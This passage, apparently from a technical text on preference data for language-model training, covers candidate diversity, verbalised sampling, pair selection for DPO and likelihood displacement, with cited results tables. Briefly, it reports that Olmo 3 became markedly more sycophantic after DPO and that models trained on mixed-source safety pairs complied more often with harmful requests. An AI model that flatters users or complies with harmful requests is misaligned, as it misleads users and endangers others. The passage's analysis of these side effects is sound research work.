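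A short calculation shows how many ordinary samples would give the same coverage. Suppose every draw has the same probability $p$ of being traditional. Then 15% coverage from four draws means

$$1-(1-p)^4=0.15,\qquad p=1-0.85^{1/4}\approx 0.04.$$

To reach 60%, the developer needs $n$ draws such that $1-(1-p)^n\ge 0.60$, which gives $n\ge \ln 0.40/\ln 0.96\approx 22.4$, or 23 draws. The same calculation for survival values gives 9 draws.

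These numbers are minimums because prompts differ. Extra samples add little for prompts that easily produce a traditional response and nothing for prompts that never do. If half the prompts never produce one, coverage cannot exceed 50%, however many samples the developer draws. Someone must also find the traditional response among the 23 samples before showing an annotator a set of four.

### Training on the wider sets

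Wider candidate sets are useful only if training can learn from them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset that focuses on conversations about values. They used 5,463 prompts for training and 608 for testing, and built three datasets that differed in the source of the four candidates:

- independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 1
- PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models at temperature 1
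- negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B.

A GPT-4o judge picked the response in each set that best expressed a target value. The researchers then tried to move two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards that value. They used four methods: putting ten preferred examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several new responses to each prompt against one another. DPO and GRPO both started from the fine-tuned model. The same judge compared each adapted model with the original, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The DPO results were as follows.

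| Target value | Model | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 8B | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Secular-rational | 70B | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 8B | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | 70B | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 8B | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Self-expression | 70B | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
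| Survival | 8B | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | 70B | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues summarise the results of the three fine-tuning methods as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, but fine-tuning towards secular-rational values reached only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Putting examples in the prompt helped much less, and the 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 50% on survival values even with the better data.

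This is partly because the procedure chooses a response arbitrarily when the judge doesn't distinguish between the top ones. With four near-identical candidates, many labels are therefore noise, and DPO has no consistent direction to learn. Drawing candidates from 21 models helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than changing one instruction to a single model. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that different models give very similar answers.

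The same judge labels the data and evaluates the result, so a model could score well by learning that judge's quirks. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge was right 86% of the time on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that because all three datasets used the same judge, the comparison shows which candidates made the judge's preferences learnable. That is a fair defence of comparing the datasets, but it doesn't show that human users would notice changes of the same size.

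The test is also narrow. The instruction asked for diverse values and the evaluation measured values, so the experiment does not show that the same sampling improves accuracy, helpfulness or writing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call the positive result weaker than the negative one, and would have liked to show gains on other kinds of preference.

They then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, annotators saw three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree instead of treating one person's choice as everyone's. Recruitment was less even than the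 researchers had planned, with 69% of the Indian annotators male, so they also released subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

### Answers in one pass, or one at a time

Writing all the candidates in one output is sometimes called enumeration. An alternative, iterative sampling, makes a separate call for each response and includes the earlier responses in the prompt. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with independent sampling on the school maths problems of GSM8K. They tested five Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters at temperature 0.6.

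They aimed for five solutions per problem with independent and iterative sampling. When the model wrote all its solutions in one pass, they let it decide how many to write. To measure variety in method as well as wording, they extracted the arithmetic steps from each solution and calculated the share of distinct steps in each set. The last column below shows the gap between their maximum and minimum accuracy, which equals the share of problems whose set contained both a right and a wrong answer.

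| Model | Sampling | Solutions recovered | Mean accuracy | Distinct steps | Sets with right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Independent | 4.8 | 91% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | One pass | 3.9 | 90% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | One at a time | 4.8 | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Independent | 4.2 | 91% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | One pass | 2.8 | 90% | 64% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | One at a time | 4.9 | 91% | 80% | 3% |
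| Qwen3-14B | Independent | 4.9 | 94% | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | One pass | 3.6 | 92% | 57% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | One at a time | 5.0 | 73% | 59% | 23% |

Both alternatives produced more varied calculations. The one-pass scores benefit from smaller sets of solutions, which leave less room for repetition, but iterative sampling was more varied than independent sampling even with about as many solutions. Accuracy did not fall much except in two cases. It fell by 21 points for iterative sampling with the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 89% to 73% for one-pass sampling with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the loss to answers that their software failed to read.

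The last column shows that, except where accuracy dropped sharply, the alternatives gave no more mixed sets, which supply pairs of right and wrong solutions, than independent sampling did, and often gave fewer. The models found new ways to reach the same correct answer. That variety is useful for training on method or explanation, but independent sampling remains a sensible default for training on correctness.

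The methods also differ in computation and running time. Independent calls can run in parallel on several machines. A single pass produces all the responses in one call, so a reasoning model can reason once for all of them, but the output is long and the model may stop early. Iterative calls must run in sequence, and each must process all the earlier responses. With eight responses of 500 tokens, the later calls together reprocess $28\times500=14{,}000$ tokens, unless the server caches its earlier computation.

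With either alternative, training normally pairs each response with the user's original prompt, without the added request for something different. A response that was likely under the longer prompt may be very unlikely under the original one, so the data can be off-policy even when the policy generated all of it.

### Verbalised sampling

Verbalised sampling asks for several answers together with a probability for each. A typical instruction requests five responses and may add that each should have a probability below 0.10. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed it as a remedy for the narrowing that follows preference training, which they trace to the people who supply the labels. Their hypothesis is that annotators favour familiar text. If $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real usefulness of a response and $\alpha$ the strength of this bias, the reward becomes

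$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

apart from noise. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The exponent works like a lower temperature. If one of two equally good jokes is twice as likely as the other under the reference policy, it becomes 4 times as likely after training when $\alpha=\beta$, and 64 times as likely when $\alpha=5\beta$.

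To check for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct, and compared their helpfulness ratings with their probability under two base models. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 and 0.65. Some of this preference for typical text may be deserved, because equally correct responses can differ in clarity. If the bias is real, a wider candidate set solves only part of the problem, because annotators may keep choosing the most conventional response.

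The argument for verbalised sampling is that a model asked for a joke typically gives the most familiar one, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes typically gives a varied set. The model writes the probabilities in that distribution as text, so a developer shouldn't treat them as measured sampling rates.

In creative writing, verbalised sampling raised embedding-based diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. Much of the gain may come simply from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with verbalised sampling. For poems the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so asking for probabilities as well appears to have added more there.

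*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the verbalised prompt had no advantage over a well-worded request for every answer. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within its first 100 responses to that request, against 77.6% with the original verbalised prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the request and 89.3% with the verbalised prompt. A developer can therefore start with a plain request for different answers and ask for probabilities as well only if a trial shows that they help.

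Both lists and basic verbalised sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models. Quality also fell when Zhang, Yu and colleagues requested too many answers in one call, so they usually asked for five and repeated the call. Verbalised sampling still improved the trade-off between diversity and quality across the temperatures they plotted, from 0.4 to 1.4, so it can be combined with temperature adjustment.

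They also trained models on the results, but with ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. Models trained on 1,000 synthetic maths questions averaged 30.6% on three benchmarks when the questions came from ordinary prompting, 34.3% when they came from lists and 36.1% when they came from verbalised sampling. That experiment varied the questions, whereas preference data needs varied responses to the same question.

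### Earlier checkpoints and base models

If post-training narrows a model's outputs, an earlier version of the same model should offer more variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured this with Tülu 3, an open model family built on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, with public intermediate checkpoints. On poem continuation, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score was 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalised sampling, it stayed around 30% at every post-training stage.

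The checkpoint from before DPO was thus about twice as varied as the one after it and could already follow instructions, so it is a practical second source for a developer who has kept it. The base model is harder to use. It learned to continue text, so it can finish a poem, but it may answer a question with another question or a page of forum replies. The diversity score comes from embeddings, so both rambling and originality raise it. A developer who samples from a base model will therefore probably have to discard many responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not test whether preference training benefits from the rest.

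### The case against mixing models

Candidates from other models can add knowledge and styles that the policy lacks, but they can also let DPO lower its loss without improving the policy's answers. If every chosen response comes from GPT-4o and every rejected one from the policy, DPO lowers its loss by raising the probability of anything that distinguishes GPT-4o's text, such as its usual opening or its use of bullet points, whether or not that feature makes an answer better. When both responses come from one model, these features appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so their effects largely cancel.

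In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this problem in safety training. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on preference pairs built from the same 10,000 prompts. In the single-model version, the policy wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. Some other versions paired a rejected response from the policy with a chosen one from GPT-4o, a larger open model or a human-labelled dataset. In the rest, the reward model picked from the pooled responses of 6 or 11 models.

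The source of the candidates made little difference to average scores on general benchmarks. For the three models with results in the main text, averages stayed within about two points, and self-generated data did as well as the pool of 11. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes differed more. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, Mistral 7B scored 0.50 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 0.39 with self-generated data. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 0.37 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.43 with self-generated data.

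Safety results differed much more. Wang and colleagues gave each trained model harmful requests from a standard set and counted how often GPT-4o rated the response maximally harmful. Models trained on their own responses complied least often, followed by those trained on the pools. Models trained on direct pairings with a stronger model or a human-chosen answer complied most often.

The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, but declined slowly with self-generated pairs. A simple linear classifier also separated chosen from rejected responses far more easily in the GPT-4o data, and across datasets, attacks succeeded more often after training on data that was easier to separate. One would expect these results if the policy had learned to recognise the source of a response instead of what makes it safe.

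The evidence for that explanation is correlational. Unlike the others, the self-generated pairs take both responses from the same source, and that source is the policy. None of the versions took both responses from one other model, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated. The safety test also used only 100 responses per model. Even so, the result is a strong reason to measure safety separately after training on mixed sources, because the problem did not show up in the general benchmarks.

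### What published recipes do

Mixing sources is common. For each prompt, UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, takes responses from four of 17 models and has GPT-4 rate them. For Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote a prompt and compared two responses from different variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar method, using two models that Meta had trained with different data mixes and alignment recipes. Responses from variants of one model are likely to be more alike than responses from unrelated models, which should leave fewer irrelevant cues to learn.

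Olmo 3, a fully open model family from late 2025, relies on a gap in quality between the sources of its chosen and rejected responses. Its developers found that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their model worse, but that the same text gave a useful signal when they paired it with much weaker responses and trained with DPO (*Olmo 3*, 2025). According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), this part of the data has 125,000 pairs, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. For another part, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of a pool of 23 open models.

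*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. However, the chosen and rejected responses in its weak-model datasets differed in more than quality. The rejected responses were generally longer and had a narrower vocabulary, possibly because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. In Tülu 3's preference data, by contrast, chosen and rejected responses had almost the same average length, 444 and 441 tokens respectively.

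Fixed pairings of a strong and a weak model have since had mixed results. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used five such pairings to train Qwen2 1.5B. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.55 points overall and by 1.32 with the best pairing. The preference mix made for OLMo 2 1B raised them by 3.18 points, and its largest gain, 9.2 points, was on a test of instruction following.

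The choice of candidates can also have side effects. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the strong-against-weak pairs produced more sycophancy than training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1. No judge reads the responses in strong-against-weak pairs, so training can treat the stronger model's bad habits as preferred behaviour.

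### Trying out a new source

Before paying for labels, a developer can run the earlier 100-prompt check on both the old and new sources, with the same prompts and candidate sets of equal size. If the new source adds groups that a user would value, it is worth labelling a small batch of its candidates.

Those labels also show how well a response's source predicts whether it is preferred. If the new model wins 95% of its comparisons with the policy, the rule "prefer the new model's style" reproduces 95% of those labels without judging content. The developer can add pairs in which both responses come from the same source, or find prompts on which the policy's own answer wins. If the new model still wins almost every time, plain fine-tuning on its answers is a useful baseline, though the Olmo 3 results show that it isn't always the better choice.

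## Picking the pairs to train on

Eight scored responses form 28 possible pairs, but most recipes train on only one, usually the best response against the worst. The assumption is that a wider score gap makes a better pair. This is true up to a point, and experimental results conflict on how much the gap matters compared with the quality of the chosen response.

### Why a near-tie teaches little

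Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than the other's has only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. If 1,000 judges labelled such a pair, about 525 would favour the better response and 475 the worse, so all but about 50 of the labels would cancel out. The DPO loss includes the label but not the size of the gap, so at the start of training a wrong label on a near-tie has the same weight as a correct label on a pair with a large gap.

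A reward model hides this problem because it always ranks the same two responses the same way. The labels look consistent, but a tiny difference in score is still weak evidence of what people prefer.

Even a correct label teaches nothing if the responses don't differ in any relevant way. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows this with a simplified policy that describes each response by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$ and learns a weight for each feature, starting from zero. One DPO step on a pair changes the weights $v$ by

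$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,v^\top\delta)\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step follows $\delta$, the difference in features. If two blue-sky explanations differ only in length, training on them can change only the weight on length. If their features are identical, nothing changes. CHES filtering applies a related idea to real models by dropping pairs whose internal representations are too similar.

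Some near-ties are still informative. When one explanation is more accurate, the other is clearer, and judges split evenly, their labels show how people trade accuracy against clarity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that under Bradley-Terry, a single label gives the most information about the size of the reward gap near a 50–50 split. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) accordingly favours pairs that differ in their features but are not trivial to judge. But such labels are useful only in large numbers. At a reward gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,600 labels before the expected majority is two standard errors from an even split.

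The simplest remedy is to drop every pair whose ratings differ by less than a set minimum, but a strict threshold leaves little data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum difference from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

### What a larger pool buys

Drawing more responses per prompt widens the gap between the best and worst response without losing prompts. The table shows the expected gap if the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution. The last column shows how many of the paired responses come from the middle half of that distribution.

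| Samples | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Paired responses from the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 31% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 10% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1% |

Each doubling of the number of samples adds less to the expected gap than the one before. The gap also scales with the standard deviation, so a large pool of similar responses can give a smaller gap than a small pool of varied ones. If the standard deviation halves, eight samples give an expected gap of 1.42 times the original standard deviation, down from 2.06 with four samples before the halving. Getting back to 2.06 would take more than 30 samples.

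The last column shows the drawback of a larger pool. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied reward models trained on pairs in which the chosen response is the best of $N$. A larger $N$ makes each comparison clearer, but middling responses rarely appear in a pair, so the pairs provide little evidence about how to order them. The paper recommends a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main constraint. For example, at one pair per set, a budget of 800 responses gives 100 pairs in sets of eight or 400 in sets of two.

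They also worked out which reward function this data teaches. If the rejected response is an independent draw from the same distribution, and no single response is very common, their result is approximately

$$r(y)\approx (N-1)\ln F(y)+\text{constant},$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of responses that score no higher than $y$. The learned reward thus reflects a response's rank in the pool, not how much better it really is. At $N=8$, a response at the 90th percentile gets $7\ln(0.9/0.5)\approx4.1$ points more than the median response. Now suppose the developer raises the temperature and half the pool becomes nonsense that scores below everything else. The same two responses move up to the 95th and 75th percentiles, and the difference between them shrinks to $7\ln(0.95/0.75)\approx1.7$. Bad samples widen the overall range but make it harder to learn what separates a good answer from a decent one.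 The advice from Pukdee and colleagues is to shape the distribution so that more samples fall between the responses whose comparison matters.

### Choosing by position in the reward distribution

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether larger pools of responses improve DPO. They used two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, one they had fine-tuned themselves and the developer's Instruct version. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they drew between 5 and 200 responses at temperature 0.8 and scored them with a reward model. They evaluated the trained models on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

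Pairing the best response with the worst stopped helping as the number of samples grew. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20 and 43.0% with 60. It fell to 42.0% with 400 samples, although the training loss had gone down.

They then fixed the pool at 200 responses and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for each prompt. From each pool they took the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. These seven positions make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of the four models. The table gives the win rates when the highest-scoring response was the chosen one.

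| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B, own fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B, own fine-tuning | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| $\mu$ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
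| *No DPO* | 7.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 17.6% |

Choosing a rejected response near $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best for all four models, by 0.7 to 5.0 points over choosing the lowest-scoring response. Training on pairs of two high-scoring responses helped little, as one would expect when the scores are nearly equal.

The exact position matters less than the rule implies. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the results for $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$ and $\mu$ are within half a point of one another, and the standard error of a simple win rate on 805 questions can be as high as 1.8 points. The evidence is stronger that the very bottom of a large pool is a poor source of rejected responses. Small pools mostly avoid this problem. With normally distributed rewards, the expected minimum reaches $\mu-2\sigma$ only at about 30 samples. This fits the Llama results, where the performance of best-against-worst pairs was still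 improving at 20 samples and had declined by 60. With eight samples, the worst response lies at about $\mu-1.4\sigma$ on average, so these results give a developer no reason to avoid it.

For larger pools, Xiao and colleagues propose using the best of all $n$ samples as the chosen response and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. With 400 samples, this raised Llama 3 8B Instruct to 49.1%, about four points more than pairing the best and worst of five samples, but it took 80 times as much sampling. They also quote an earlier team's five-sample results for the same model, which were 48.2% with DPO and 53.7% with SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference policy. The choice of loss and training settings can therefore matter as much as using a far larger pool.

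It is unclear why the worst responses do harm. A plausible explanation is that the worst of 200 responses often fails in an obvious way, so the policy can learn to recognise the failure without learning what makes a good answer better. The low training loss on these pairs fits that account but doesn't prove it. Xiao and colleagues put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and argue that a large gap saturates it, leaving little to learn. This is less plausible because the loss uses the policy's own log-ratios, not those scores. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* points out, every pair starts with the same weight whatever its rating gap.

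### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, on prompts from UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst.

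On UltraFeedback, training with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7% to 36.5%. Using the second-best response as the rejected one lowered the score only to 33.6%, while using the second-worst as the chosen one, with the worst still rejected, lowered it to 25.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the same two changes lowered the score from 20.9% to 19.6% and 15.2%, respectively.

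Lowering the quality of the chosen response also narrows the gap between it and the rejected one, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore kept the chosen responses identical and varied the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points added 1.4 points to the AlpacaEval score, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another dataset added 0.8. By contrast, raising the chosen responses by two to three reward points while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7 to 9 points.

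They also mixed in rejected responses sampled from the policy. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain, and they did not test larger shares. Truthfulness did not benefit, and with good chosen responses the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

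In a more extreme version, the chosen responses stay fixed and every rejected response comes from the current policy. Pan and colleagues show that for small $\beta$, DPO then behaves much like ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Pushing down responses in proportion to how often the policy produces them has no net effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to one, so only the push towards the chosen responses remains. In their experiments, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback, and 19.0% and 18.7% on Open Assistant 2.

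### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to a still weaker one, even when fine-tuning on the weak response makes the model worse.

DPO can teach a model the direction in which two responses differ and move it far beyond either example. The clearest demonstration uses bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average was 6.1, close to the original 5.9.

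A formula from Pan and colleagues helps explain this. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses, drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

At $\beta=1$, with rejected responses from the reference policy, this simplifies to $\pi_w$, so the policy imitates the chosen responses. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its reference probability multiplied by $2^{10}=1{,}024$ before rescaling. Pan and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones, but their formula sets no such limit when $\beta$ is small. The heading experiment also shows the risk of amplifying a difference when more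 of it isn't better.

The effect also appeared in ordinary training. The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's preference data, which relies on much larger models and GPT-4o, gave 63.0. They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired models' responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training.

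Both papers find that a model learns nothing from a pair of responses that don't differ in quality, and that widening the gap eventually stops helping. But Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses kept improving the results, whereas the delta-learning experiments showed little benefit from improving them once they were as good as the responses of the model being trained. Both started from the same model, so the choice of starting model doesn't explain the disagreement.

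The choice of benchmark explains part of the difference between the two results. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval, while the delta-learning result is an average over 11 tests. Qwen 2.5 3B also scored higher on AlpacaEval than Tülu-3-8B-SFT did before this training (17.8 against 12.2), and training on Qwen's responses raised Tülu to 36.1. Responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored only 7.2, raised Tülu to 15.8. On this benchmark, the better source of chosen responses gave the larger gain in both papers. GSM8K is a cleaner example of learning from weaker responses. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 there and Tülu 76.0, yet training on the Llama responses paired with those of a 1-billion-parameter model raised Tülu to 81.5.

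Improving the chosen response isn't enough if the rejected one improves too. *Olmo 3* reports that switching to newer models to generate responses for an older preference recipe didn't improve results until its developers built pairs with a large gap in quality. Developers can therefore aim for chosen responses at least as good as the policy's own, make sure the rejected ones are clearly worse, and then spend any remaining budget on better chosen responses.

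### Covering different kinds of failure

A single rejected response can show only one way of going wrong, and the lowest-scoring few are often near-duplicates. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO* (active multi-preference optimisation), train on one chosen response and several rejected ones at once. The chosen response is the one with the highest reward. They compared three ways to pick the rejected ones:

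- *Bottom-k* takes the responses with the lowest rewards.
- *Coreset* groups the response embeddings into $k$ clusters and takes the lowest-scoring response from each.
- *Opt-Select* looks for $k$ responses that lie close to as many poor ones as possible.

Opt-Select looks for the set $S$ that minimises

$$\sum_i e^{\bar r-r_i}\,\min_{j\in S} d_{ij},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ the average reward and $d_{ij}$ the distance between two embeddings. Poor responses get more weight, so the cost is high if any of them is far from every selected response. The method assumes that lowering the probability of one response also lowers that of its neighbours.

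Gupta and colleagues sampled 32 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.8% for bottom-k, 52.4% for clustering and 51.6% for Opt-Select. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, bottom-k scored 35.3%, clustering 39.4% and Opt-Select 37.9%. A best-against-worst baseline scored 47.6% on AlpacaEval and 34.6% on Arena-Hard, but it used a different loss and only one rejected response, so bottom-k is a fairer baseline for the other two methods. Compared with bottom-k, using clustering to cover more kinds of failure added 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.1 on Arena-Hard.

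Clustering can also reject good answers. In the blue-sky set, three clusters might separate the six scattering explanations, the claim about the sea, and the torch-and-milk suggestion. The method would then reject the torch-and-milk response as the lowest-scoring member of its cluster, even though it is the only member and may be one of the best answers. Rejecting only responses below a quality threshold would prevent this. DivPO favours rare responses among the good ones, so it might use this response as the chosen one.

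Elaborate selection methods also need to be compared with a simple baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active with random pair selection in online DPO, keeping the prompts and the labelling and training budgets fixed, and found that random selection was hard to improve on.

### Gaps that come from length or the judge's errors

Picking the responses with the highest and lowest scores also tends to pick the judge's largest errors. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and each accounts for half the variance within a candidate set. Then half the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is error. With eight samples, the expected gap is 2.85 standard deviations of the score, of which 1.42 are error. Drawing more samples widens the gap but leaves the share of error unchanged, or increases it if extreme errors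 are more common than extreme differences in quality.

Length is the easiest bias to check. Before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of *Olmo 3*'s GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs built from a strong and a weak model. Some of the extra length may reflect better answers, but a policy can also lower its loss on these pairs by writing more.

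*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a way to measure such shortcuts when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, a rule that looks only at this feature predicts the label with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have bullet points, a rule that uses bullet points to pick out the chosen response is right 70% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make it less accurate. A feature can also favour the chosen response in maths and the rejected one in conversation, so an overall accuracy near 50% may hide two strong shortcuts. The paper suggests that such shortcuts explain why its fixed pairings did worse than the preference mix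 from many models. Using more models to generate the responses closed part of the gap, even without a judge.

A developer can run the same check on any preference dataset by predicting the labels from length and formatting alone, separately for each type of prompt. If these predictions are often right, the developer can rescore the pairs with a second reward model and read those on which the two models disagree to see which gaps come from the first model's errors. The models won't disagree because of a length bias they share, so it is also worth including some pairs whose responses are about equally long.

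## What happens when the two responses in a pair are too alike

Training on two very similar responses can cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely even as the loss improves. If the model represents both responses in much the same way, making the rejected one less likely also makes the chosen one less likely.

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −41, and training lowers these to −48 and −60. The margin grows from 1 to 12, and at $\beta=0.1$ the DPO loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.29. But the drop of 8 in log-probability makes the chosen response $e^8$, or about 3,000, times less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability that both responses lost has gone to responses that no judge compared.

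*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### One prompt and one token

Their explanation starts with responses of a single token. The model turns the prompt into a vector $h$, the *hidden embedding*. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_v$, and the token's raw score is the dot product $W_v\cdot h$. A DPO step on a chosen token $w$ and a rejected token $l$ moves $W_w$ towards $h$ and $W_l$ away from it, which raises the chosen token's score. But the step also moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, which raises the score of every token whose vector points that way.

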